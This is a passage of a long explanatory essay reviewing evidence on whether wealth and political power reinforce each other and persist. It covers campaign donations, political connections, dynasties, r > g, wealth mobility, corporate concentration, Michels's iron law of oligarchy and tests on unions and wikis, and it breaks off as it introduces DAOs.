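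Money can still help decide who governs. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* documents a nearly fivefold rise in the share of US political contributions that came from wealthy people, and argues that the money causes politicians to vote in their interest. But donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether the money changes votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, who were all donors, but told only a random selection of the offices that the members had donated. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment shows that donations increase access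 to officials, but not that they change how politicians vote.

Rich people can also take office themselves. Motolinia, Klašnja and Weschle (2025) found in *The Super Rich and the Rest* that when campaigns need more money, legislatures end up with more wealthy members, and that the very richest gain most.

### Can a dominant firm avoid regulation?

Companies can gain power over policy without donating anything. Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, argue that voters can't commit today to how they will regulate tomorrow, and that firms exploit this by making investments they can't reverse. Suppose a pollution rule is worth $10 to each household. If the only power company in a region builds a clean plant from the start, the rule costs each household $6 in higher bills. If the company builds a dirty plant, enforcing the rule means replacing the plant, which costs each household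 $14. Once the dirty plant is built, voters prefer not to enforce the rule. The company foresees this, so it builds the dirty plant.

In Gratton and Lee's model, a firm's power to avoid regulation rises and falls with its market power. In their example, a competitor with a clean plant could take over the firm's customers and make enforcement easy again. Bans on lobbying would not help, because the firm in the model does not lobby. They recommend institutions that allow voters to commit, such as supermajority requirements and independent oversight of industry standards. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often firms behave this way.

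*Political Power and Market Power* (Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, 2021) followed American companies from 1999 to 2017 and found that lobbying spending rose after mergers and stayed higher. Companies might merge and lobby more for the same reason, such as growth in their industry, so the paper also used industry-wide merger waves to predict which companies would merge. This removes the influence of each company's own plans, and the result was similar. The paper shows that larger companies spend more on politics, but not that they gain more from it.

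Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya modelled both directions in *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022). In their model, a politician can shield a leading firm from competition in return for political support. This increases the firm's market power, and with it the support it can offer. The loop has a limit, because a firm that is far enough ahead no longer needs much protection. The politician therefore gains little by helping it pull further away and would rather keep it dependent. This limit arises from the politician's self-interest rather than by design, and it doesn't necessarily help consumers, because a politician who benefits from protecting firms doesn't want real competition either.

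### What is a friend in office worth?

Powerful people may have been rich or talented before they gained power, so their wealth alone doesn't show that political power brings wealth. Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) avoids this problem by using rumours about the health of Suharto, the president of Indonesia until 1998. A rumour that a president is ill isn't evidence of how well a company is run. So if shares in companies close to the Suharto family fall more than other shares when such a rumour spreads, the difference must reflect the value of the connection.

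Fisman studied how Indonesian share prices responded to several rumours about President Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997, using a consultancy's ratings of how much each company depended on him. The better-connected companies lost more value each time, and the gap was wider when the market as a whole fell further. Fisman estimated that if Suharto had suddenly died, the best-connected companies would have lost more than a fifth of their value relative to the least connected.

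Fisman and four colleagues later tried the same method in the United States, in *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012). They estimated the value of a company's personal ties to Dick Cheney at zero, because the shares of connected companies did not react to news of his heart attacks or to changes in the odds that he and George W. Bush would win the 2000 election.

American connections may be worth more when officials have unusual freedom to act. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016), Acemoglu and four other economists studied the news in November 2008, during the financial crisis, that Timothy Geithner would become Treasury secretary. Over the next ten trading days, shares of financial firms with ties to Geithner gained about 12 percent relative to other financial firms. They fell back when tax problems threatened the nomination. Share prices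 only reflect what investors expected Geithner to do for these firms, and those expectations may have been wrong. Still, the three studies are consistent with each other if a connection's value depends on how much an official is free to give away.

Studies of politicians' own wealth suggest that winning office enriches some of them. In India, candidates for parliament have had to disclose their assets since 2003. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared winners with runners-up, and looked separately at very close elections, where luck largely decides who wins. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster a year. The gains came from those who became ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points faster. In Britain, Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found in *MPs for Sale?* (2009) that winning a seat roughly doubled the wealth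 that Conservative politicians left when they died, but had no such effect for Labour ones.

### Does office lead to more office?

Political power can also lead to more political power directly, rather than through wealth. In *Political Dynasties* (2009), Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Jason Snyder studied members of the US Congress since 1789 and found that those who served longer were more likely to have relatives who later entered Congress. To rule out the possibility that some families are simply better at politics, they compared members who narrowly won re-election with members who narrowly lost it, since the families in the two groups should be much alike. The narrow winners were still more likely to have a relative follow them, so holding power itself helped the family.

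The same paper reports that the share of members of Congress from political families has fallen over time and is lower where elections are more competitive. Holding office helps a politician's relatives get into Congress, but other forces have kept this feedback from concentrating seats in a few families.

Winning office helps a politician's relatives gain office much more in some countries than in others. Pablo Querubín's *Family and Politics* (2016) found that in the Philippines, candidates who barely won their first election were about five times as likely as those who barely lost to have a relative in office later. Brenda Van Coppenolle's *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (2017) made the same kind of comparison and found no effect in Britain, where parties rather than families largely control who gets to stand.

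### When the powerful lose their legal power

Extending the vote to the many may not weaken the link from wealth to influence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model (*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, 2008), when a reform gives citizens more de jure (legal) power, the elite responds by spending more on de facto power, such as lobbying, bribery and armed intimidation. The elite is small enough to organise, and it has more to gain from controlling economic policy than any one citizen does.

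Suppose citizens have 3 units of power and the elite has bought 5. The elite's chance of controlling policy depends on its lead of 2 units. Now the citizens win the vote, which gives them 4 more units, for a total of 7. The elite had stopped buying power when another unit was no longer worth its price, and that point depends only on the size of its lead. So it pays for 4 more units, which restores its lead of 2, and it controls policy as often as before.

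This exact offset depends on the difference form of the contest success function. If the chance of control depends instead on the ratio of the two sides' power, the same elite raises its spending only from 5 to about 5.2, and its chance drops from 63 to 43 percent. The results for contests between rival families also depended on which form was used.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. After the Civil War, freed slaves gained the vote, but the planters kept their land. The planters used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black citizens from voting, and they kept running plantations with poorly paid Black labour. Offsetting the Black vote took them decades, and the effect didn't last. *Valuing the Vote* (2014), by Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, compares southern states with and without literacy tests. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished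 the tests, the states that had used them sent more money to counties with larger Black populations.

The wider evidence is also mixed. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2015), by Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors, found that countries collected more tax relative to their income after becoming democracies, but found no reliable fall in inequality. Elites may have blocked reforms that would have reached the poor, or the middle class may have kept most of the benefit.

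### How large is the loop?

Nobody has measured both ratios in the same place, but the studies allow some rough estimates. In the American surveys, people at the 90th percentile had nearly three times the income of those in the middle. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only they wanted, against 26 percent for the middle, or about 1.4 times as many. At that rate, 10 percent more income went with about 3.5 percent more influence.

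Gilens and Page's regression gives a much larger number. Even if the coefficient for average citizens is at the top of its margin of error, 0.19 instead of 0.03, the affluent have four times as much influence, and 10 percent more income brings roughly 14 percent more influence. Enns's simulations suggest that the same 1,779 questions are also compatible with no link from income to influence. The lower figures are more believable, because the regression depends on the uncertain survey correction and because the European data show no larger tilt toward the affluent in more unequal countries.

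To estimate how much wealth political influence brings, suppose an Indian minister and a defeated candidate start with equal assets, and the minister's grow 20 percentage points faster a year. After five years the minister has more than twice as much. If the minister has ten times the candidate's influence, 10 percent more influence brings roughly 4 percent more wealth. If the minister has only twice the influence, it brings about 12 percent more. American companies close to Cheney gained no wealth from the connection.

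Multiplying 0.35 by 0.4 gives 0.14, which means a 10 percent lead in wealth would grow to less than 12 percent before levelling off. This is only an illustration, because it combines a figure for American voters with one for Indian ministers. But it suggests that among the merely affluent, wealth and power do not reinforce each other nearly enough for a lead to keep growing. The product could be much higher for people the surveys miss, such as billionaires who own newspapers, or in countries where a ruler can hand out monopolies, as Suharto did.

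But a loop can matter even if its product is well below 1, because wealth also persists without political help. Suppose a family gets a single windfall instead of a lasting advantage, and passes on 60 percent of its lead in each generation. If politics returns another 40 percent, the lead stays the same size. With the same political return, the lead grows by a tenth each generation if the family passes on 70 percent, and shrinks by a tenth if it passes on 50 percent. The weaker the political loop, the more the outcome depends on how much of a fortune survives from one generation to the next.

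## Do the same families and firms stay on top?

According to premise 3 of the argument, advantages outlast shocks and the death of their holders. Economic data are useful for testing this because tax offices and magazines have recorded who owns what for decades. But most published figures give the top group's share without following particular families or firms, so they measure concentration but not persistence.

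### What r > g implies

The French economist Thomas Piketty made the inequality r > g famous in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). When the average yearly return on wealth, r, exceeds the economy's growth rate, g, old fortunes can grow faster than output and wages. Piketty argued that r had exceeded g for most of history, and expected the gap to widen as growth slowed.

A return on wealth (r) above the economy's growth rate (g) doesn't by itself raise the rich's share of wealth, because the rich also spend money and pay taxes. Suppose r is 5 percent, g is 2 percent and a family has $100 million, which earns $5 million a year. If the family pays $1.5 million in tax and spends another $1.5 million, its fortune grows by 2 percent, as fast as the economy. If it spends more, its fortune grows more slowly than that.

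Inheritance can matter as much as spending. If the owner has two children who both marry people without money, each new household starts with half the fortune. To make up for this within thirty years, each half has to grow more than 2 percentage points a year faster than the economy. If both children marry people as rich as themselves, each household starts with as much as the owner had.

Luck also affects where concentration ends up. The economist Matthieu Gomez worked out how in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016), which he updated in 2019. Let µ be the average yearly growth of rich households' wealth relative to the economy, and ν the standard deviation of their yearly shocks. The share of the top group then settles where the Pareto exponent equals 1 − 2µ/ν². Gomez measured ν at about 27 percent for the richest Americans. If the same figure held for the whole top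 of the distribution, the results would be:

| Rich households' average growth relative to the economy | Long-run Pareto exponent | Long-run share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −3.6% a year | 2.0 | 10% |
| −1.8% a year | 1.5 | 22% |
| −0.9% a year | 1.25 | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0 | Approaches 100% |

Concentration settles only if the average rich household's wealth keeps growing more slowly than the economy, because lucky newcomers keep adding to the top. A wider gap between r and g brings µ closer to zero and raises the level at which concentration settles. The gap leads to endless concentration only if µ reaches zero, which requires returns to exceed growth, taxes and spending together. Piketty similarly argued in a 2015 article that a larger gap supports greater and more persistent inequality but not an endless rise.

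### Do larger fortunes earn more?

Piketty also worried that richer people might earn higher returns. This amounts to increasing returns to scale (p above 1), so it could lead to "a radical divergence in the distribution of capital".

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office has unusually good records of what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used these records from 2004 to 2015. The average return on wealth was 3.8 percent a year after inflation. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th percentile before tax, and 10 points higher after tax.

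The 18-point gap is a poor measure of the advantages of large fortunes, because people at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned, and interest on their debts pushed their returns far below zero. For financial wealth alone, the gap between the two percentiles was only 1.6 points. But among people with positive net worth, returns rose steadily with wealth, and fastest in the top fifth, mainly because the rich own private businesses.

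A dollar that people in the top 0.1 percent invested in 2004 had grown to $2.40 by the end of 2015, against $1.50 for people at the 75th percentile. That is about 8.3 percent a year against 3.8. However, Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by their wealth in 2015, so some were at the top because their investments had done well. In another test, they avoided this problem by ranking people by their financial wealth in 2004, and they adjusted for each portfolio's volatility. Returns over the next eleven years still rose with starting wealth.

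So p was probably above 1 for Norwegian fortunes before taxes and spending, at least in that period. After taxes it was closer to 1. Norway's wealth tax is a deliberate check on concentration, so an account of how much wealth concentrates by default has to leave it out.

High returns, whether from ability or luck, pass only weakly from parents to children, and less reliably than wealth does. If one father's returns rank 50 places out of 100 above another's, his child's returns rank about 8 places higher on average. Children of the fathers with the very highest returns quickly fall back toward the average. The link between fathers' and children's wealth, by contrast, is strongest at the top.

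### How much has concentration risen?

The best-known estimates of American wealth come from Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016). American tax returns record income but not wealth, so Saez and Zucman estimated wealth from the income it produces. If bonds pay 2 percent on average, a person with $20,000 of interest probably owns $1 million of bonds. By this method, the top 0.1 percent's share of wealth rose from 7 percent in 1978 to 22 percent in 2012.

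Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick objected in *Top Wealth in America* (2023) that the rich earn higher interest rates than other people, much as in Norway. If the person with $20,000 of interest earns 4 percent, the bonds are worth only $500,000. This correction makes the rise in top wealth shares much smaller but doesn't remove it. In their corrected estimates, the top 0.1 percent held 15.7 percent of American wealth in 2016, 4.6 percentage points more than in 1989, and the top 1 percent held 33.7 percent, up 6.6 points.

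Economists also disagree about income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman found that the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income grew from less than 10 percent in 1978 to more than 15 percent in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), found a much smaller rise before taxes and little change after taxes and government transfers. The two teams disagree mostly about who receives the income that never appears on tax returns. Even if Auten and Splinter are right, wealth could still have become more concentrated, since fortunes depend on asset prices and saving as well as yearly income.

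Over a longer period, wealth concentration has both fallen and risen. Atkeson and Irie (2020), in *Understanding 100 Years of the Evolution of Top Wealth Shares*, modelled a century in which top American wealth shares fell from a peak in the 1920s to a low around 1980 and then rose again. Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli found in *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century* (2018) that British wealth concentration fell dramatically between 1914 and 1979 and then stopped falling.

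Low income inequality doesn't guarantee low wealth inequality. Between 1993 and 2000, the top 0.1 percent of earners received about 3 percent of income in Norway and 7.8 percent in the United States. The wealthiest 0.1 percent held similar shares of wealth in the two countries, at 12.5 and 13.6 percent. Fagereng and colleagues suggest that returns on wealth vary among people about as much in Norway as in the United States, which would be enough to produce similar shares of wealth at the top.

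The Guardian's *Wealth growth has been strongest for the world’s ultra rich* (2025) shows that the wealth of the 50 richest people grew by 8.5 percent a year over 30 years, against 2 to 4 percent for the poorest half. At those rates, wealth grows nearly twelvefold at the very top and two- or threefold at the bottom. But the chart tracks positions in the ranking, which different people may hold over time.

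### Incumbents and newcomers

The top group's share of wealth can rise even while the combined share of its original members falls. Suppose the three richest people in a country own 10, 6 and 4 percent of its wealth. A year later they own 10, 7 and 2 percent, and somebody who used to own 3 percent now owns 6. The top three now hold 23 percent instead of 20, but the original three hold only 19. The top share rose because the newcomer replaced one of them.

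Gomez applied this kind of accounting to Forbes magazine's list of the richest Americans, using a slice of the population that contained 400 households in 2017. This group's share of American wealth grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1983. People already at the top contributed 1.9 percentage points because their wealth grew faster than the economy, and newcomers who displaced them contributed 2.3 points. Deaths and population growth subtracted 0.3 points. In the published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023), newcomers still account for about half of the rise.

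The same accounting gives very different results for the richest people in China and Russia between 2010 and 2017 (Gomez, 2023, *Supplement to “Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares”*).

| Contribution to yearly growth of the top group's share (%) | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already at the top | 3.1 | −2.5 | 6.9 |
| Newcomers | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Deaths and population growth | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
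| Total | 3.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

In China, the people who started at the top fell behind the rest of the country, but newcomers more than made up for the share they lost. In Russia, the established billionaires pulled further ahead of the rest of the country. The figures for people already at the top are imprecise, since they cover about 50 billionaires in each country over seven years. Still, a rising top share is clearly a poor guide to whether the same people are gaining.

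Fewer than 10 percent of the households on the 1983 Forbes list were still on it in 2017. If the same fraction of the remaining households had left every year, half of the original list would have gone after about ten years. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu use this kind of turnover to reject Piketty's conclusion in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, though they accept that r is greater than g. They agree that inequality has grown but attribute it to high asset prices and very high top incomes, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015).

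Leaving the Forbes list does not mean becoming poor. Making the list took about $75 million in 1982, when it first appeared, and $2 billion in 2017. A family that had $75 million in 1982 and earned 7 percent a year would have had about $800 million by 2017, far too little for the list but enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. Fagereng and colleagues found that roughly half of Norway's top 1 percent in 2015 had not been in it in 2004. But people who started in the top 1 percent and had very poor returns typically dropped only to between the 97th and 98th percentiles.

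Turnover among the richest Americans has also slowed. Gomez finds that newcomers added 3.0 points a year to the top share between 1983 and 1993, but only 1.4 points between 2005 and 2016. About half of the decline occurred because different companies' yearly returns became more alike. The other half came from inequality itself, because a stroke of luck of a given size lifts fewer people into the top when the gap between the top and everybody else is wide. When newcomers increase concentration, they can therefore make it harder for others to reach the top.

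Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, confirmed the slowdown by tracking families instead of individuals. When Steve Jobs of Apple died in 2011 and his widow, Laurene Powell Jobs, replaced him on the list, they counted one continuing dynasty. Among the top 200 families, the correlation between a family's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Meanwhile, the 50 richest families' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 to almost 55 percent. Fernholz and Hagler acknowledge that part of the apparent slowdown may be an artefact, because Forbes's early lists were probably less reliable and errors in them would look like turnover.

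### Six centuries in Florence

A few decades may be too short to tell whether families lose their position. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, linked people in Florence in 1427 with taxpayers there in 2011 who had the same surname. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, meaning that if one surname's bearers earned ten times as much as another's in 1427, its bearers today earn about 10 percent more on average. The link is stronger for real wealth. Their VoxEU summary, *What's your (sur)name?*, adds that people are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if that occupation was common among their supposed ancestors.

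It is remarkable that any advantage remains after about 20 generations. If each generation had passed on half of its advantage, a tenfold lead would have shrunk to a lead of less than 1 percent within eight generations. For the elasticity to be 0.04, each generation must have passed on about 85 percent. Barone and Mocetti think that there was almost no social mobility before industrialisation, and that grandparents and more distant ancestors may have effects of their own.

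The result is better evidence for slow decay than for lock-in, since at least nine-tenths of the original gap has gone. The method has limits, because people who share a surname need not be related, and averaging over them hides the rises and falls of individual families. Families that died out or moved away are also missing, although Barone and Mocetti tested for this and report that it does not change the result.

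### Fortunes lost in a war, and fortunes won in a lottery

The American Civil War ended slavery, which wiped out a huge amount of slaveholders' wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. Yet their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other families by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

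Ager and colleagues think that marriage and connections to other elite families helped the sons recover, and that skills and entrepreneurship mattered less. This supports premise 3, because the families' advantages survived a very large shock. But the study compares families that were all rich before the war. It shows that those who lost more caught up with those who lost less, but it doesn't show that the Southern elite as a whole regained its old place in the country.

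If losing money makes little difference after two generations, gaining it may not make much difference either. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie tested this in *Shocking Behavior* (2016) using the 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave away Cherokee land. Nearly every white man in the state took part, and the winners received land worth about as much as everything the typical man owned. Decades later, the winners' sons were no richer, better paid or more literate than the losers' sons.

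The prizes were modest compared with a planter's fortune, so the lottery does not show that large windfalls disappear. But together the two studies suggest that families pass on social position more reliably than money. A one-off confiscation that leaves marriages, friendships and land ownership alone may therefore hold a rich family back for only a generation or so. Luck that brings money without connections may also fail to found a dynasty, so the Gibrat model seems to overstate the lasting effect of luck on real families.

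### Do large firms keep their lead?

Firms don't divide their assets among heirs, so they might hold on to an advantage for longer than families do. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of American tax statistics that group corporations by size. Since the early 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations has risen from 70 to 97 percent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent from 47 to 88 percent. The rise was stronger before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and stronger afterwards in services, retail and wholesale trade.

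It is hard for any one recent policy to explain a rise that has lasted a century and reached different industries at different times. The rise fits the view that economies of scale favour large firms. Measures meant to limit concentration, such as the antitrust law the United States introduced in 1890, have not stopped the trend, although it might have been steeper without them.

National concentration can rise while customers get more choice. For example, if ten towns each have two independent shops, all the same size, each shop has half of its town's trade and 5 percent of the national total. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes a third of the trade, leaving the independents a third each, the largest firm's national share rises from 5 to 33 percent, but the largest share in each town falls from 50 to 33 percent.

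Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found this pattern in many American industries, in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021). The evidence for retail is disputed. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo, using sales of particular products, found that local concentration had risen too. Kwon and colleagues take no position on market power, and report no long-run trend in corporate profits as a share of sales. A national chain may therefore have no more power over its customers than the shops it competes with, but it has far more money to spend on lobbying.

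Lists of named companies suggest that most of the largest corporations of 1931 were no longer among the largest in 2018, which the tax statistics can't show because they don't identify individual firms. Only about 50 of the companies on Fortune's first list of the 500 largest American firms, from 1955, were still on it in 2019. The business historian Leslie Hannah followed the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 until 1995, and found that about half had disappeared and only about a fifth were still in the top 100.

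The Fortune figure exaggerates the turnover somewhat, because the list covered only industrial companies until the 1990s. Firms also leave such lists when another large firm buys them, which increases concentration. Even so, the leading firms change over a few decades, while the leaders' combined share keeps growing.

A firm can last without keeping the same people in power. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that as corporations grew, ownership scattered among thousands of shareholders and control passed to managers who owned little of the company. A founder's heirs can thus lose control of a growing firm to managers, who then direct its money and workers.

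## Do organisations fall under the control of their leaders as they grow?

Unlike most shareholders of a large corporation, members of a trade union or a democratic party often expect to run the organisation. According to Michels's iron law of oligarchy, control passes to a few leaders even in these organisations. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, compare Michels's party officials with the managers in Berle and Means's corporations. In both cases, people whose job is to represent others gain enough freedom to serve their own interests.

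Michels drew the law mainly from the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the world's first socialist party with a million members, and reports that Michels was active in it from 1902 to 1907. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, writes that it won a third of the vote in 1912 and promised to govern the country as democratically as it claimed to govern itself. If a few people controlled even this party, other organisations seemed likely to end up the same way.

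### How delegates become permanent leaders

The argument starts with size. If everyone in a club of ten speaks for three minutes, a meeting takes half an hour, but with 1,000 members it takes 50 hours. Large organisations therefore choose delegates, whom they keep under tight control at first. *Oligarchy*, a selection from Michels's 1911 book, describes an early league of Italian farm workers whose chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election. Before negotiating over wages, its representative needed written authorisation signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot.

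As the work becomes more complicated, choosing delegates by lot stops being practical. Officials have to understand labour law, taxation and parliamentary procedure, so organisations begin to train them. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 got jobs in the movement as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual work. Michels thought such schools widened the gap between leaders and members, although nobody intended this.

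Holding office then makes it easier to keep. Drochon lists three advantages leaders have over ordinary members. They know more about the organisation's affairs, they control its newspapers and can travel to meetings at its expense, and they get constant practice in speaking, writing and organising. They also manage its funds. A challenger who spends all day in a factory has none of these advantages. This is the feedback in premise 1, with experience and information in the role that money has elsewhere.

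Meanwhile, most members stop taking part. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters belonged to a local branch. Fewer attended meetings, and about half a dozen people sat on the executive committee. Members were grateful to leaders for past sacrifices and glad to let somebody else do the work. Olson's free-rider problem also discourages them from spending time checking the accounts. Michels also blamed a German instinct for obedience, which is a stereotype and adds little to the argument.

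Finally, leaders defend their posts. A worker who has become a salaried official may have to return to the factory after losing an election. In some places, SPD leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. When young socialists started their own movement, the party and the unions set up a committee to lead it, with four seats for the young socialists and eight for themselves.

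Leaders could also threaten to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist members of the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a dispute with party members over a general strike. All but three were re-elected. Michels took this as proof of the leaders' hold over party members, but the voters may have agreed with them about the strike.

Leaders whose income depends on an organisation also have a reason to keep it going after it has served its purpose. Tolbert and Hiatt give the example of the March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money for research on polio. When scientists developed a vaccine in the 1950s, the charity had a full-time staff and long-term contracts for its premises. It began raising money to fight birth defects instead of closing. Sociologists call this goal displacement.

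Michels summed up the argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Drochon cites the political scientist Philip Cook's point that, in the original German, Michels wrote only that organisation means a tendency toward oligarchy. Michels also thought that leaders who stay united almost always defeat the members, but that ambitious newcomers can replace them. His iron law is therefore mainly a claim about the concentration of power. It depends on premise 5, that the winners stay united, and it allows the people at the top to change.

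### What would count as oligarchy?

Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected in a letter of December 1910. He wrote that a shoemaker has some power over customers who can't make shoes, but customers also have power over the shoemaker because they pay. In the same way, party officials have expertise, while members have votes and pay subscriptions.

Michels thought the SPD's leaders had betrayed the workers by giving up revolution for gradual reform. But many workers may have wanted higher wages and shorter hours more than a revolution, in which case the leaders were doing what members wanted. Michels's experience was also unusual. According to Drochon, it came largely from the party's small Marburg branch, where many members were printing workers who deferred to university-educated people like Michels. Workers in big industrial cities were more defiant.

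In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), the sociologist Darcy Leach tried to define the "oligarchy" in the iron law of oligarchy. She calls an organisation an oligarchy if an entrenched minority holds power that the members don't regard as legitimate, and usually gets its way even against the majority's wishes. By this definition, a hierarchy with salaried officials isn't an oligarchy if members can overrule or replace them, but a group with no formal leaders can be one if the same few friends always decide.

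By this standard, much of Michels's evidence is incomplete. It shows that a few people ran the SPD, but it seldom shows that they got their way when most members wanted something else. The studies of wealth and American policy had the same problem.

### The printers who kept replacing their leaders

The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in the decade after the Second World War and described it in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two lasting parties that competed for office, its top posts changed hands fairly often, and members took an active interest in its politics.

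Lipset and his colleagues traced opposition within the union to events in its history that had made it respectable. Tolbert and Hiatt describe the rules and working conditions that sustained it, and these closely match the steps of Michels's argument.

| Step in Michels's argument | What worked against it in the printers' union |
|---|---|
| Members can't all meet, so delegates decide | Members could call a vote of the whole union and elected its leaders directly |
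| Only the current leaders know how to run things | Frequent changes of office gave both parties people with experience |
| Members stop taking part | Printers worked odd hours, socialised with one another and often discussed union politics |
| Leaders can't afford to lose their posts | Officials earned little more than the members |

The union's direct elections and the right to call a vote were designed to limit its leaders' power, while the odd working hours limited it by accident. The union therefore disproves an iron law, but not the weaker claim that power concentrates where nothing deliberate prevents it. Lipset and his colleagues thought that few unions would meet these conditions, and called their conclusions almost as pessimistic as Michels's.

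Thomas Diefenbach argued in *Why Michels' "Iron Law of Oligarchy" Is Not an Iron Law* (2019) that none of Michels's steps is inevitable, and that an organisation can block each of them with suitable rules and habits. Members can rotate jobs, for example, or limit how long anyone holds office.

How hopeful this is depends on whether leaders need every step to take over. If they do, blocking one step is enough to stop them. If members' apathy alone is sufficient, an organisation has to prevent apathy whatever else it does. The printers' union doesn't show which is true, because it had all its safeguards at once, and Tolbert and Hiatt conclude that it is impossible to separate the safeguards' effects.

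Some organisations block the first step by refusing to delegate. The sociologist Joyce Rothschild-Whitt studied worker-owned cooperatives and similar groups that made all important decisions by consensus. They rotated jobs, shared specialist knowledge and kept pay differences small. But consensus gives every member a veto, and the sociologist James Coleman warned that an organisation that can act only unanimously may be unable to act at all. Tolbert and Hiatt think few organisations can limit delegation this much.

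An oligarchic organisation can also change course later. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman interviewed organisers for *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) and compared American local unions that had substantially changed their goals and tactics with others that had changed little. Three things set the revived unions apart: a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of those leaders had been activists outside the labour movement, and the parent union had pressed for change.

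These unions overcame the conservatism that Michels expected, but they are weaker evidence that unions can avoid rule by a few. Much of the pressure to change came from above, and new leaders can make a union more militant without giving its members more control.

### A test on 683 wikis

Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, are a useful test because they remove some of the causes Michels had in mind. Members don't need a hall big enough to hold them all, and a wiki can appoint any number of administrators for free. Administrators can delete or lock pages and block users.

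Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, used records of every edit on wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1 percent and dropped those with faulty data, which left 683. The typical wiki in this group had 218 contributors and 7 administrators. They checked week by week how three things changed as the number of registered contributors grew, holding constant the wiki's age, its number of pages and how busy it was.

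- *New administrators.* With ten times as many contributors, the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week were about 38 percent lower.
- *Work on rules and policies.* Administrators made about 6 percent more edits to the pages where members discuss how to run the wiki.
- *Overruling other people.* Administrators undid about 11 percent more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill left out newcomers' edits so as not to count the removal of spam and vandalism.

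All three results point in the direction Michels predicted, but the last two are small. The paper's text reports that contributor growth of 1 percent goes with increases of 3 and 5 percent, about a hundred times what its own regression coefficients imply. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week.

The result for new administrators is larger but needs careful interpretation, because wikis that gain contributors usually also gain pages and become busier. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all grew tenfold, the same regression predicts that the odds of a new appointment would rise by more than a third rather than fall. Administrators would still become a smaller share of the membership, because recruitment would grow far less than tenfold.

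The regressions also measure how often newcomers become administrators, not how long existing administrators keep control. Some wikis looked much more democratic, while others clearly fit Michels's description. Seattle Wiki, for example, kept growing until the data ended in 2010 but appointed no administrators after late 2005.

An earlier case study reached the opposite conclusion about Wikipedia itself. Piotr Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifying facts developed, and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. A study of one policy on one website is weaker evidence about wikis in general, but unlike counts of edits, it can show how decisions happened.

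### Organisations that sell votes

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) manage money and software through rules recorded on a blockchain. People who hold a DAO's tokens can vote on its decisions, usually with one vote per token, or delegate their votes. Many DAOs present themselves as an alternative to rule by managers, and their records are public.

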